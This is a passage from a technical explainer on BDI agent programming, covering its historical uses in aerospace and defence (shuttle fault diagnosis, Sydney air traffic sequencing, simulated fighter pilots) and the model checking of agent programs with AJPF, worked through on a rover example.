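The condition is above the line and the step it permits is below. T_Ap is the set of applicable plans, and S_Ap is the programmer's selection function, which returns a plan p and the values θ of its variables. If the agent is at the plan-selection stage, SelAppl, it records the chosen plan in the part of T labelled ρ and moves to AddIM, the stage that adds the plan to an intention. Nothing else changes. For the agent on its way home, T_Ap initially contains the train and bus plans. If S_Ap returns the train plan, the next configuration has that plan in ρ.

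With such rules for every stage, a run of the program becomes a sequence of configurations. A model checker can treat each configuration as a state and follow every step the rules allow. As in the rover example, B is the belief operator, and B raining is true in a configuration if `raining` follows from the beliefs in ag. In 2004, Bordini and Moreira defined belief, desire and intention exactly for AgentSpeak agents, and researchers used these definitions in model checking.

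Vieira and colleagues point out that earlier standards for communication between agents lacked such definitions. The standards explained a message in terms of what its sender and receiver believed, but applied to all kinds of software. Nobody could determine whether an old database program connected to such a system complied with the standards, because they didn't define what a database believed.

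A proof about an agent depends on the rules being complete. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* presents a later formal model of the language and identifies omissions in Rao's original account. Vieira and colleagues leave out plan failure to keep their rules readable, so their rules cover the agent's choice of the train plan but not its switch to the bus when that plan fails. Verifying the switch would require additional rules. The interpreter must also follow the rules, or a proof about them may not apply to the running program.

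### What the programmer has to supply

The cycle specifies how an agent uses plans, but somebody has to write them. If the trains are late, the buses are on strike and it is raining, the agent in the example fails to get home even with a taxi waiting outside, because it has no plan for taking a taxi and the standard design gives it no way to create one.

The designers accepted this partly because working out plans from first principles takes a great deal of computation. Georgeff and Ingrand add that an agent often learns how best to complete a plan only after starting it. The agent in the example doesn't find out about the delay until it reaches the station, so a complete plan made in advance could have been wasted effort. They also argue that choosing between ready-made procedures is a form of planning if the choice uses any information, and remark on "just how weak the planning component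 can be" when an agent has a rich library. But the shuttle came with detailed malfunction procedures for its astronauts, which PRS could use as plans. In a field without such experience to draw on, a programmer would have to work out most of the library first.

A programmer can easily add a taxi plan without changing the other three, because the code that sets a goal does not specify which plan to use. Deciding when the agent should prefer the taxi is harder. If the taxi plan's context condition is always true and the interpreter chooses at random, the agent will sometimes take a taxi when a train is about to arrive. To prevent this, someone must decide the order of preference, which the programmer can then implement by ranking the plans, writing a selection function or metalevel procedure, or restricting the taxi plan to cases where the agent believes there is no train or bus.

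The standard agent does not learn from experience either. If there are never any buses on Sundays, it may still walk to the bus stop every Sunday. Researchers can remedy this by adding other components. Georgeff and Ingrand suggested that an agent could choose between plans based on how often they had succeeded, and a metalevel procedure could use a record of those successes.

*Planning in BDI agents* surveys systems that add a planner to the agent. Some planners write new plans, so an agent given a description of what taxis do could create a plan to take one when its other plans had failed. Others help the agent choose from its existing library of plans, for example by predicting that walking to the station would mean leaving the bicycle behind.

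Planners and learning therefore answer the objection that BDI agents can only do what someone wrote down, but they have drawbacks. A planner may need more time than the agent has, and its predictions are only as accurate as its descriptions of each action's effects. If a planner or a language model writes a plan during a run, that plan was not in the library when engineers verified the agent. They must either check it before the agent uses it or have already proved a property that holds whatever the plan contains.

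## What did these agents do in aerospace and defence?

From the late 1980s, engineers used BDI agents to work through fault procedures for the space shuttle, advise air traffic controllers in Sydney, stand in for fighter pilots in combat simulations and choose a route for a small unmanned aircraft. Most of these systems were prototypes. The combat simulations are the most likely to have been used long term, but the agents in them flew only simulated aircraft.

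| System | Task | Who or what supplied the plans | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS for the shuttle's thrusters | Diagnose faults and guide the crew | Shuttle malfunction manuals | Tests on a purpose-built simulator |
| PRS for the shuttle's robot arm | Handle the arm's malfunctions | Shuttle malfunction procedures | A plan for simulator tests |
| OASIS | Put arriving aircraft in order and suggest instructions | Developers working with aviation authority staff | Trials on live radar data |
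| Air combat demonstrator, then SWARMM | Simulate pilots and teams | Defence researchers | In-house simulation; developers call the wider programme's simulations "deployed" |
| Agent on the Avatar unmanned aircraft | Choose between two waypoints | Not reported | Flight test |
| Intelligent Battlespace Advisor | Flag suspicious aircraft and ships | System analysts working with air battle managers | Unclear |

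### A stuck sensor on the space shuttle

The shuttle's reaction control system used small thrusters to turn the spacecraft. Each of its three modules had a fuel tank and an oxidiser tank, both pressurised with helium. In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand (1990) describe how they turned the crew's written malfunction procedures into plans for PRS.

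The system had two PRS agents that sent each other messages. The first, RCS, contained most of the malfunction procedures, much as they appeared in the manuals, and dealt only with pressures and valve positions. The second, INTERFACE, read the sensors and worked out which ones were reliable. Neither agent could move a valve by itself. When RCS needed one closed, INTERFACE asked an astronaut to change the switch and then waited for an indicator to show that the valve had moved.

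In one scenario, two sensors measure the pressure in an oxidiser tank, which is normally 245 pounds per square inch (psi), and one of them jams at 170 psi.

1. The low reading sets off an alarm.
2. The alarm triggers a procedure in RCS, which asks INTERFACE for the tank's pressure to make sure that the alarm is valid.
3. Meanwhile, the disagreement between the two sensors triggers a plan in INTERFACE. It waits a few seconds in case the mismatch is temporary, then checks whether either reading is outside normal limits. The reading of 170 is, so INTERFACE treats that sensor as faulty.
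4. INTERFACE ignores the faulty sensor and reports 245 psi.
5. RCS concludes that the alarm was false.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. If INTERFACE answered the request first, it would average the two readings and wrongly report about 207 psi. Georgeff and Ingrand prevented this by labelling some plans as "safety handlers" and writing a metalevel procedure that runs them before anything else.

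The rule for picking the faulty sensor came from astronauts and mission controllers, and it could pick the wrong one. Suppose the tank really was losing pressure and the other sensor had jammed at 245. The low reading would again be the one outside normal limits, so INTERFACE would judge the working sensor faulty, and RCS would dismiss a genuine alarm unless some other plan caught the mistake.

Other scenarios needed longer procedures. When a regulator failed and the pressure rose above 300 psi, RCS had the crew shut off the faulty supply line and open the backup. It then waited for the pressure to drop below 300 psi before having the crew put the backup valve under computer control, because the shuttle's computers would otherwise have closed it again. For a leak, it asked the crew to close every valve in the leaking system and then looked for the section where the pressure was still falling.

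The researchers ran all of this on a simulator they had built, not on flight data. Georgeff and Ingrand called the experiments a "severe and positive test", but they didn't report how many faults they tried or the success rate. They also wrote that critical research problems remained before the system would be reliable enough for real space operations. They planned to test it next on the main shuttle simulators at NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 1995, Rao and Georgeff listed shuttle diagnosis among several "large-scale applications", but Lucas and Goss (1999), in *The Potential for Intelligent Software Agents in Defence Simulation*, called it a "demonstrator", which fits the published tests better.

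NASA also considered PRS for the shuttle's robot arm. *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation* (Hiers, 1990) describes a plan to encode the arm's malfunction procedures, build a crew interface and run fault scenarios on a high-fidelity simulator at Johnson Space Center. One aim was to judge whether PRS might suit Space Station Freedom, which NASA was then planning. The paper gives no results, so it shows NASA's interest in PRS but not what the agent could do.

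### Sequencing aircraft into Sydney

At Sydney airport, a controller called the Flow Director decided the order in which arriving aircraft landed. In good weather, up to 60 aircraft an hour could land on two intersecting runways, but other runway combinations could reduce this to 12. The Flow Director estimated when each aircraft could arrive, assigned it a landing time and asked pilots to change speed, circle or take a different path. Other controllers kept the aircraft safely apart.

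OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) was a system for advising the Flow Director. The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute built it on PRS with staff from the Civil Aviation Authority. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes one agent for each arriving aircraft and five global agents. The global agents coordinated the work, sequenced the aircraft, modelled the wind, checked that proposed instructions kept aircraft far enough apart, and communicated with the Flow Director. Each aircraft agent predicted its aircraft's arrival, monitored its progress and proposed ways to meet the assigned landing time.

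Ljungberg and Lucas work through an example with three aircraft of the same type, which must land at least three minutes apart on a single runway.

| Aircraft | Expected landing | Earliest possible | Assigned landing | Suggested instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | 01:00 | Speed up from 300 to 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:01 | 01:03 | Slow to 280 knots, or fly 7.5 nautical miles further |
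| S2 | 01:03 | 01:02 | 01:06 | Slow to 260 knots, or fly 23 nautical miles further |

This schedule delays N by one minute and S2 by three, for a total of four minutes. If S1 kept its expected time, N and S2 would each have to land another minute later, for a total of six. The agent for N also considers having the aircraft circle, but rules this out because circling normally takes at least four minutes. The Flow Director then chooses one of the remaining options, such as the slower speed.

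Suppose N reaches a radio beacon a minute late. Its agent detects the delay and suggests returning to 300 knots, which gets the aircraft to the runway at 01:03 as planned. If the aircraft were too late for that, the agent would ask for a new landing time, and S2 would have to move as well.

According to Rao and Georgeff, the sequencing agent was single-minded, meaning that it kept to a sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in that order or that the next aircraft could not meet its assigned time. A change in the wind alone did not make it start again.

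Much of OASIS was conventional. Its sequencing agent found landing orders with A*, a standard search algorithm, and the search could be interrupted at any time to give the best order found so far. Ordinary numerical code predicted the arrival times. It would therefore be hard to credit any benefit from OASIS to its BDI design alone.

*Artificial Intelligence To Aid Airport Traffic Flow*, published in Australian Aviation in 1991, announced OASIS as a system "for initial use by Sydney ATC". A year later it was still running in a simulated environment, although it could handle realistic peak traffic of 65 arrivals over three and a half hours. By 1995, Rao and Georgeff had reported parallel evaluation trials at Sydney, with live radar data and up to 70 or 80 agents running at once. The word "parallel" suggests that the trials ran alongside the controllers' normal work. A promotional description,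 *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, adds that the prototype "successfully completed operational tests" in April 1995, and that a commercial version called HORIZON was due in late 1997. But Lucas, who had helped to build OASIS, still called it a prototype in 1999, and none of these accounts mentions regular service.

In the system that Ljungberg and Lucas describe, the agents made suggestions, the Flow Director chose among them and pilots flew the aircraft. Rao and Georgeff write that the aircraft agents were "responsible for flying the aircraft", but this is true only of the agents' internal model.

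Two conventional programs were already in use by 1992: COMPAS, written in FORTRAN and C, at Frankfurt since 1989, and MAESTRO, written in Ada, at Orly, near Paris. Ljungberg and Lucas point out that both handled only one runway and that COMPAS neither suggested detailed instructions nor monitored progress. OASIS was more ambitious, but they do not compare how much delay each system saved. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes air traffic control as still a manual task, in which tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do. It says that automated decisions still seem distant.

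### Simulated fighter pilots

Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO) simulated air combat to evaluate equipment and tactics for the air force. Its models of aircraft, radar and missiles were detailed, but each tactic was a decision tree, which became very large and difficult to modify when several aircraft were involved. In 1990, DSTO invited proposals for modelling how pilots assess a situation (Goss and Murray, 1996, *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aircraft Systems*). The Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute proposed a system based on PRS. Time and money limited the first version to representing, choosing and carrying out tactics, so the agents received information about other aircraft directly from the simulation instead of interpreting sensor data.

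The institute designed the architecture and trained DSTO's staff to use PRS, while DSTO provided the air combat expertise and developed the tactics. The resulting demonstrator had a small set of tactics and represented each aircraft as a simple moving point. Each aircraft and each team had an agent. A team agent chose a tactic, such as a pincer attack, and sent messages asking its members to adopt the intentions the tactic required. It then suspended its own intention until they reported that they had finished. The aircraft agents had only low-level plans, such as turning to a heading or firing a missile.

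A 1992 paper that Goss and Murray reprint includes a plan for evading an enemy aircraft:

- If the aircraft has no missile in flight towards the enemy, it turns directly away.
- If both sides have missiles in flight, it turns as hard as it can, to the limit of the angle its radar can cover.
- If only its own missile is in flight, it keeps a constant angle to the enemy.

An analyst who wanted a more careful response to an incoming missile could add branches based on the time to impact. With less than 10 seconds left, the aircraft would make the same hard turn. With 10 to 20 seconds, it would spiral while keeping its radar locked on the enemy, and with more than 20 it would turn away. The plans were diagrams, so the analyst could add these branches without changing the code for the aircraft and missiles.

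The paper adds that the analyst "need not worry about the modifications affecting other tactics". That is true of the code, but a modified tactic can still change the situations in which other plans are used. For example, an aircraft that turns away sooner will end up in a different position, where a different plan may apply.

The Smart Whole AiR Mission Model (SWARMM) followed the demonstrator. It used dMARS, the successor to PRS, and was meant to have more realistic physics. In February 1996, Goss and Murray still described its abilities in the future tense. By 1999, Lucas and Goss were calling it a success and the first application to use BDI agents in teams. They credited it with encouraging DSTO to build BattleModel, a simulation for studying a planned early-warning aircraft, and a demonstrator for land combat. DSTO was also using JACK in a decision-support system for land commanders.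 Lucas and Goss had an interest in this success, since Lucas worked for the company that sold JACK and Goss worked for DSTO.

*Simulating Fighter Pilots* (Heinze, Papasimeon and colleagues, 2008) reports "a strong history of deployed operational simulations" at DSTO since 1990 and describes four successful systems. "Deployed" means that people used the simulations, not that agents flew combat aircraft. This history is still the strongest evidence that BDI agents in defence became more than prototypes, because an organisation doesn't usually keep building on a technology for 18 years if it gets nothing from it.

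It is harder to say whether the agents fought like real pilots. Goss and Murray note that researchers can check a missile or radar model against experimental data, but can gain confidence in a whole combat model only by comparing it with studies involving aircrew. They report no such comparison for the PRS demonstrator. They also remark that optimal behaviour is easier to produce than imperfect human behaviour, which is a problem if the purpose is to find out how real pilots would fare.

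### A choice between two waypoints

In the 2000s, a BDI agent made a decision on board a real aircraft. *Flight International* reported that an Avatar, a small unmanned aircraft made by Codarra Advanced Systems, had changed its own flight plan over an army range north of Melbourne. DSTO organised the test, and Agent Oriented Software supplied the decision-making software. According to Steve Nichols of *Flight Daily News*, the aircraft weighed five kilograms and the software ran on a Hewlett Packard iPAQ handheld computer. Neither article states that this software was JACK, but JACK was the company's agent product.

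The course was two kilometres long, with two optional waypoints, one about 500 metres east of the original track and the other about 500 metres west. People gave the agent both waypoints, and its only decision was which would make the route quicker. It used wind readings derived from GPS and data on the aircraft's flight performance to choose. The autopilot then flew the aircraft to that waypoint, and the agent had no part in stabilising or steering it.

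Nichols reports that the software's maker called the event the world's first truly autonomous flight under the control of an intelligent agent. The company's managing director, Andrew Lucas, said that the software let unmanned aircraft work "essentially thinking for themselves". He foresaw fleets that would organise their own search patterns, and told Flight International that one operator might someday control ten aircraft. The flight showed that a BDI agent could run on very modest hardware, use live data and direct an autopilot. But the articles don't give the number of flights or the time saved, and a short conventional program could also have compared two routes.

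### Recent work

Agent Oriented Software later developed C-BDI, an agent platform in C++. *AOS drives AI innovation* (Levick, 2023) describes its use in the Intelligent Battlespace Advisor, part of a larger system for managing air battles. The advisor assigns an agent to every aircraft or ship that the sensors track, to look for suspicious behaviour. For example, a civil flight running half an hour early might set off an alert in a system that only matched patterns. The advisor estimates the wind from the speeds of other civil aircraft, so it can attribute the early arrival to a 100-knot tailwind and raise no alarm. If operators ask why there was no alert, it can give them this explanation.

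Air battle managers help write the plans, and if the advisor raises an unwanted alert during trials, they can trace its reasoning on a diagram and have the plan changed. The company claims that the advisor significantly reduces false alarms, but Levick's article, which the company reprinted, includes no alarm rates and doesn't make clear whether the advisor was in service.

There is little public sign of BDI agents in operational aerospace or defence use in 2025 or 2026. Some of the work on simulated operators has moved to language models. The Australian Department of Defence's *The training force of the future* (2026) describes a project to add AI agents to a simulator for training command-and-control staff. The researchers first asked whether they could train agents to behave like expert operators, then turned to large language models so the agents could talk naturally with trainees. The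 department does not describe these as BDI agents.

### What the agents could do

These agents were good at carrying out an expert's procedure when several things were happening at once. PRS could check a suspect sensor while a request for its reading was waiting, and OASIS could correct one late aircraft without rearranging the rest. Both could recover only from the kinds of failure for which someone had already written a response. None of the systems had to handle a fault or tactic entirely outside its plan library, and their developers reported no tests of that kind.

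The published measurements are mostly of scale, such as 65 arrivals in three and a half hours or 70 to 80 agents running together. They show that the software could keep up with the traffic, but not that its advice was better than a controller's. Ljungberg and Lucas also call OASIS "inherently robust", arguing that if one aircraft agent failed, the others would keep working. This argument from the design is reasonable, but they do not report testing it by switching off an agent.

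Rao and Georgeff state that when plans replaced the FORTRAN rules for pilots in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change a tactic fell from two months to less than a day. They do not say how many changes this covers or who timed them. The switch also separated the tactics from the rest of the simulation and let analysts edit them as diagrams. Both changes would have saved time in any architecture, so the figure is better evidence for readable, separate plans than for beliefs and intentions.

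The developers report no formal verification of any of these systems. Lucas and Goss write that the BDI approach "provides for the verification and validation of the model", but they give no example of a verified agent. Researchers did verify an unmanned-aircraft agent years later, but it flew only in simulation. PRS came closest to a formal guarantee, with its limit on the time needed to detect an event. Georgeff and Ingrand argued that users could prove the system would handle every event in a bounded time if they could also work out how long their metalevel procedures took.

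To rule out the mistake with the two pressure sensors, someone would have to check a property of INTERFACE's decisions, such as "always, if INTERFACE believes that two sensors disagree, it does not report a pressure until it has decided which one is faulty". A guarantee about timing would not be enough, since INTERFACE could still report 207 psi promptly. Instead of checking such a property, Georgeff and Ingrand relied on their priority scheme and on running the scenario.

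## How does a model checker examine an agent's decisions?

A model checker for BDI agents follows every run the agent could produce within a model of its surroundings and looks for one that breaks a stated property. The first tools translated the agent program into the input language of an existing checker. A later tool, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs the agent program itself.

### Translating AgentSpeak

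Spin is a general-purpose model checker that Bell Laboratories first developed in the 1980s. It reads models written in Promela, a language with no built-in notion of a belief, goal or plan. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues describe software that translated AgentSpeak programs into Promela for Spin, or into Java for Java PathFinder, a checker from NASA.

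An exhaustive search can finish only if the program has finitely many states, but an ordinary AgentSpeak(L) program may keep adding beliefs or goals without limit. The researchers therefore used a restricted version, AgentSpeak(F). According to APICe, a research site at the University of Bologna, it disallows some features of AgentSpeak(L) so that every system has a finite number of states.

Spin checks the translation, not the AgentSpeak program itself, so a mistake in the translation could hide a fault in the agent. Suppose the programmer of the two-rule rover wrongly ranked the path plan first, and the translator reversed the order of the plans. Spin would report no error because the translated rover stops for obstacles, but the real rover would still drive at the drum.

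Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe the translated models as very difficult to understand, which would make it hard for a developer to check them against the original programs by hand. They also call writing the translators tedious and error-prone, and each new agent language needed its own translator.

### Running the agent inside the checker

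AJPF avoids a separate model by running the agent in layers:

- The agent program contains the beliefs, goals and plans, written in a language such as Gwendolen.
- An interpreter, which is a Java program, carries out that language's reasoning cycle. Developers build it from the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a set of Java classes for beliefs, plans, intentions and the most common rules for using them.
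- Java PathFinder runs the interpreter and explores its possible executions.
- AJPF adds a language for properties about agents and the search for runs that violate them.

Supporting another agent language means writing another interpreter. Dennis and colleagues took about two weeks to write the interpreter for GOAL and one week for SAAPL, a smaller language. They then verified a system in which agents written in GOAL, SAAPL and Gwendolen worked together.

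Java programs run on a virtual machine, which normally executes a program once from start to finish. Java PathFinder has its own virtual machine that can save the program's state and later return to it to try a different execution. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) calls this approach the model checking of programs, and notes that it depends on being able to determine every execution of the real program.

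AJPF lets an agent complete a reasoning cycle and then tests the statements about beliefs, goals and actions that appear in the property. Whenever the run could continue in several ways, Java PathFinder picks one and saves the others. It follows that branch until the program ends or reaches a state that has already been examined, then backtracks to the last choice with an untried option.

*The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) includes the log of such a search. The checker numbers each new state and moves forward to state 7. It then backtracks to state 5, which has no options left, and to state 4, which has one. Taking that option leads to a new state, 8, and then to state 6. The checker has already visited state 6, so it backtracks again rather than repeating the work.

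A program that only prints the numbers from 1 to 10 has a single possible run, so one test shows whether it works. An agent program can run in different ways, even though most BDI languages have no randomness of their own. The differences usually come from the order in which several agents act and from the information that reaches them.

If the interpreter counted its cycles, the count would make every state look new, even when the agent's beliefs and intentions matched those of an earlier state. The AIL's developers therefore label such variables so that Java PathFinder ignores them when comparing states. They also make it treat some stretches of code, such as the start-up phase, each as a single step.

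The checker can also miss events between two tests of the property. An agent might form an intention to perform an action, perform it and remove it from the intention before the next test. By default, AJPF records a state after every reasoning cycle, but users can make it record states only where the run branches. Dennis warns that this setting can skip states of interest.

### Reading beliefs and goals

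AJPF's property language combines linear temporal logic with operators for the agent's mental state, its actions and its surroundings. When a system has several agents, every operator except P, the one for the surroundings, also includes the name of the agent it refers to.

| Operator | True in a state if | Example for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| B p | p follows from the agent's stored beliefs | B obstacle |
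| G p | p is one of the agent's current goals | G at_waypoint |
| I p | p is a current goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | I at_waypoint |
| ID a | One of the agent's intentions contains the action a | ID stop |
| A a | The last action to change the environment was a, performed by this agent | A stop |
| P p | p is currently perceptible in the environment model | P obstacle |

To evaluate B obstacle, AJPF has the interpreter work out whether `obstacle` follows from the stored beliefs, which can involve simple rules. If the rover has stored `drum_ahead` and has a rule that a drum ahead is an obstacle, then B obstacle is true even though `obstacle` itself is not in the store. The agent uses the same procedure to test the context conditions of its plans, so the checker's result for a belief matches the agent's.

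The formula ¬B obstacle means that the agent does not believe there is an obstacle. This is weaker than believing that there is no obstacle. A rover with a failed sensor may have no belief either way, in which case ¬B obstacle is true.

AIL agents do not keep a separate list of goals, so the interpreter finds them by inspecting the intentions. When the commuter in the earlier example has just received the goal "go home", G is true of that goal and I is false of it. Once the commuter selects the train plan, both are true.

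The operator P lets a property distinguish what is true in the agent's surroundings from what the agent believes. For example, P obstacle ∧ ¬B obstacle describes an obstacle that the rover has failed to notice. But P refers to the checker's model of the environment, so it cannot show whether there is an obstacle in front of the physical robot.

Temporal operators can go outside the belief operator B but not inside it. The formula ◇B at_waypoint, "the rover will eventually believe it is at the waypoint", is allowed because AJPF can check the belief store in each successive state until `at_waypoint` follows from it. The formula B(◇at_waypoint), "the rover believes it will eventually be at the waypoint", is not allowed. To evaluate it in a single state, AJPF would need the agent to store statements about the future and have rules for reasoning with them, and BDI languages typically don't support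 this. Looking ahead in the run would only show whether the rover arrives, not whether it believes it will.

A programmer could store a belief called `will_arrive`, but AJPF would treat it as a name with no connection to arriving. The language also excludes beliefs about another agent's beliefs. Dennis and colleagues call these operators "shallow" for this reason and compare them to special predicates.

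### Surroundings that may do anything

AJPF can check only Java programs, so the check cannot include a physical robot or an external simulator. Instead, someone has to write a Java model of the environment that supplies the agent's inputs.

Exhaustive checking adds nothing to running an agent program once if the model of its environment allows only one run. A model that simply imitates the real surroundings can have this problem, as Dennis's manual shows with a program for two cars on a motorway. The first car accelerates when it receives a start signal, waits until it believes it is at the speed limit, and then tells the second car to do the same. In a simple imitation, once the car has given the command to accelerate, its speed rises by one unit each time the environment model updates, and at five units the car perceives that it is at the limit. If the model and the two cars also take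 turns in a fixed order, only one run is possible.

Dennis's usual method starts from the agent's inputs instead. The programmer lists every percept and message that can affect the agent, and the environment model may then deliver any combination of them. The first car reacts to two percepts, `started` and `at_speed_limit`, so there are four possibilities: neither, either one alone, or both. The Java code appears to make a random true-or-false draw for each percept, but during a check Java PathFinder turns each draw into a choice point and explores both values.

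Nothing in this model guarantees that the car's engine or sensors work. The property "if the car accelerates, it will eventually believe it is at the speed limit" is false because the car may never receive `at_speed_limit`. Dennis generally proves conditional properties instead. For the first car, one can assume that accelerating always eventually leads to the belief `at_speed_limit`, then prove that a car that has received the start signal will eventually perform its last action, `finished`. Engineers must justify the assumption about acceleration in some other way.

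Even so, to limit the number of branches, the standard version of this model changes the percepts only after the agent has acted. Dennis considers this comparatively safe if the agent thinks much faster than its actions take effect. This would be a poor assumption for a rover that stands still while people move drums around it.

Programmers can reduce the number of combinations further by ruling some out. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes a cruise control agent with four possible percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. These allow 16 combinations at each step. If the programmer assumes that the driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, 12 remain. The check then takes less work, but its result no longer covers a driver who presses both pedals.

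### Looking for a forbidden run

AJPF uses the standard method described earlier. It turns the negated property into a Büchi automaton and looks for a run of the agent program that the automaton accepts.

Dennis's manual includes a failed check of two agents, one holding a block and the other a flag. Each puts down what it is holding. If the block goes down before the flag, the second agent picks up the block. The property being checked, ◇B hold(block), means that the second agent eventually believes it is holding the block.

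The negation is □¬B hold(block), "the second agent never believes it is holding the block". Its automaton needs only one state besides the start, and a run can stay there as long as the agent lacks that belief. AJPF explores pairs of a program state and an automaton state. Here it found a path through program states 0 to 6, all paired with the same automaton state. According to the log, the second agent put its flag down first on this path, so it had no reason to pick up the block.

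AJPF builds these pairs as it goes, which makes verification more efficient, according to *Model Checking AORTA* (2015). It can report a counterexample without exploring the rest of the program, and it can abandon a branch once the property is certain to hold there.

### A rover that ignores an obstacle

The following Gwendolen program controls a rover. It has the same structure as a three-plan program for an unmanned aircraft that *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster) uses as a test case.

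```
:name: rover
:Initial Goals:
patrol [perform]
:Plans:
+!patrol [perform] : {True} <- +driving;
+driving : {True} <- follow_path;
+obstacle : {B driving} <- stop;
```

The rover starts with the goal `patrol`. The label `[perform]` means the goal is finished once the rover has executed a plan for it. The first plan records the belief `driving`, which triggers the second plan, and the rover follows the path. The third plan stops the rover when it comes to believe there is an obstacle, but only if it also believes it is driving. This context condition is the seeded fault, although it looks reasonable because a stationary rover has no need to stop.

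The property is □(B obstacle → ◇A stop), which means "whenever the rover believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops". Suppose the environment model can deliver or withhold `obstacle` when the rover first checks its sensors and again after every action. Suppose also that the rover handles the newest event first, which is Gwendolen's default.

The negated property is ◇(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop). A run satisfies it if the rover at some point believes there is an obstacle, and `stop` is not its latest action then or at any later time. The automaton for this property has two states, "watching" and "violating". It can stay in "watching" whatever happens. It can move to "violating" when the rover believes there is an obstacle and its latest action is not `stop`, and it can remain there only while `stop` is not the latest action. The automaton accepts a run if it can reach "violating" and stay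 there forever.

Leaving out the interpreter's internal steps, the search finds this run:

| State | What has just happened | Beliefs | Latest action | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rover starts with the goal `patrol` | None | None | Watching |
| 1 | The environment model delivers `obstacle` | obstacle | None | Violating |
| 2 | The rover finds no applicable plan for the new belief and discards the event | obstacle | None | Violating |
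| 3 | The first plan adds `driving` | obstacle, driving | None | Violating |
| 4 | The second plan runs, and the obstacle is still there | obstacle, driving | follow_path | Violating |

The rover has nothing left to do, so state 4 repeats forever and the automaton accepts the run. The third plan did not apply when the obstacle appeared because the rover did not yet believe it was driving. Gwendolen ignores a new belief if no plan applies to it, because most new beliefs need no response. By the time the rover believed it was driving, `obstacle` was no longer new and could not trigger the plan.

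A tester who always introduced the obstacle after the rover had set off would never see this fault, because the rover would already believe it was driving and would stop every time.

A second check would still fail after the obvious repair, which is to change the third plan's context condition to `True`. The rover would stop for the obstacle at state 2, but it would then continue its patrol, add `driving` and follow the path. If the obstacle was still there, nothing would make the rover stop again.

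The programmer can fix this by allowing the second plan only when the rover does not believe there is an obstacle. The property then holds on every run. But if the obstacle is there at the start and stays there, the rover now discards the `driving` event too, and would not set off even if someone later cleared the path. The property permits this because it requires only that the rover stop. The programmer would need to add a plan for when the obstacle disappears and a property to check that the patrol resumes.

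### Is the checked program the one that runs?

With AJPF, the programmer makes such repairs in the agent program itself and can then install that program on the robot. Luckcuck and colleagues list this as a benefit, and add that the check is done beforehand and does not slow the agent down. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* argues that checking the program itself also makes the result more valuable as certification evidence, which a developer gives a regulator to show that a system is safe. The evidence is about the system that people will use, so nobody has to show that a hand-written model matches it.

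This improves on translating AgentSpeak into Promela, but AJPF still does some translation. It converts the program text into AIL data structures, and its temporal search uses a compact record of the run, with a number for each state and a true or false value for each statement in the property. Both steps are automatic. The interpreter performs the first whenever it runs the agent, so an error there would affect both the robot and the check.

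The robot's behaviour can differ more from what was checked if it uses a different interpreter. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that their GOAL interpreter follows the published definition of the language, and they had changed some details. This hardly affects the result if the robot runs the same interpreter, because the check covers what that interpreter does, including its mistakes. But standard interpreters are often more efficient and up to date, which gives developers a reason to switch after the check. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* compares this to choosing between C compilers. The comparison is fair if both interpreters follow the same rules, which someone still has to establish.

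Even when the check and the robot use the same interpreter, the check runs it on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, while the robot normally runs it on an ordinary one. The version of Java PathFinder supplied with the 2024 release works only with Java 8, so a robot using a newer version of Java would also differ from the checked system in its Java version.

AJPF itself could also contain an error that makes it miss a counterexample. Dennis, Fisher and Webster tested its temporal search against well-known pitfalls, but they acknowledge that its assurance is much weaker than that of Spin's search, which has had decades of use. AJPF can export its record of the program for Spin to check, but a regulator might then want evidence about both tools. AJPF is also slow because every step of the agent involves running a large amount of Java code, as *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) points out.

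The property being checked can also be wrong. For their small aircraft program, Dennis, Fisher and Webster describe checking that if the aircraft came to believe there would be a collision, it would eventually take evasive action. Their printed formula is B collision → ◇A evade, with no □ in front. Read literally, it applies only at the start of the run, when the aircraft has no such belief, so even a program that never took evasive action would satisfy it. This may be a misprint, but AJPF would accept either version as input.

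The environment model probably requires the most trust, because examining the agent's code cannot confirm assumptions about the world. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis reports an experiment with the cruise control agent that shows how an assumption can hide a fault. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. The researchers removed this protection. The program then violated its property when the environment model allowed every combination of percepts, but passed when the model assumed that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. The researchers then ran the program in a motorway simulator where the driver could accelerate at any time. A separate monitoring program compared events in the simulator with the assumptions behind the proof, and issued a warning when it detected that the driver had violated one.

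## Did the simulated unmanned aircraft obey the Rules of the Air?

In studies from 2011 and 2014, researchers in Liverpool and Daresbury used model checking to find out whether a BDI agent flying a simulated unmanned aircraft would follow the UK's Rules of the Air. The agent eventually satisfied every formula they wrote, provided the aircraft's sensors, route planner and flight controls all worked. But regulators wrote the Rules for human pilots, and some of the formulas captured only part of what a rule required.

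### Certifying a program that replaces the pilot

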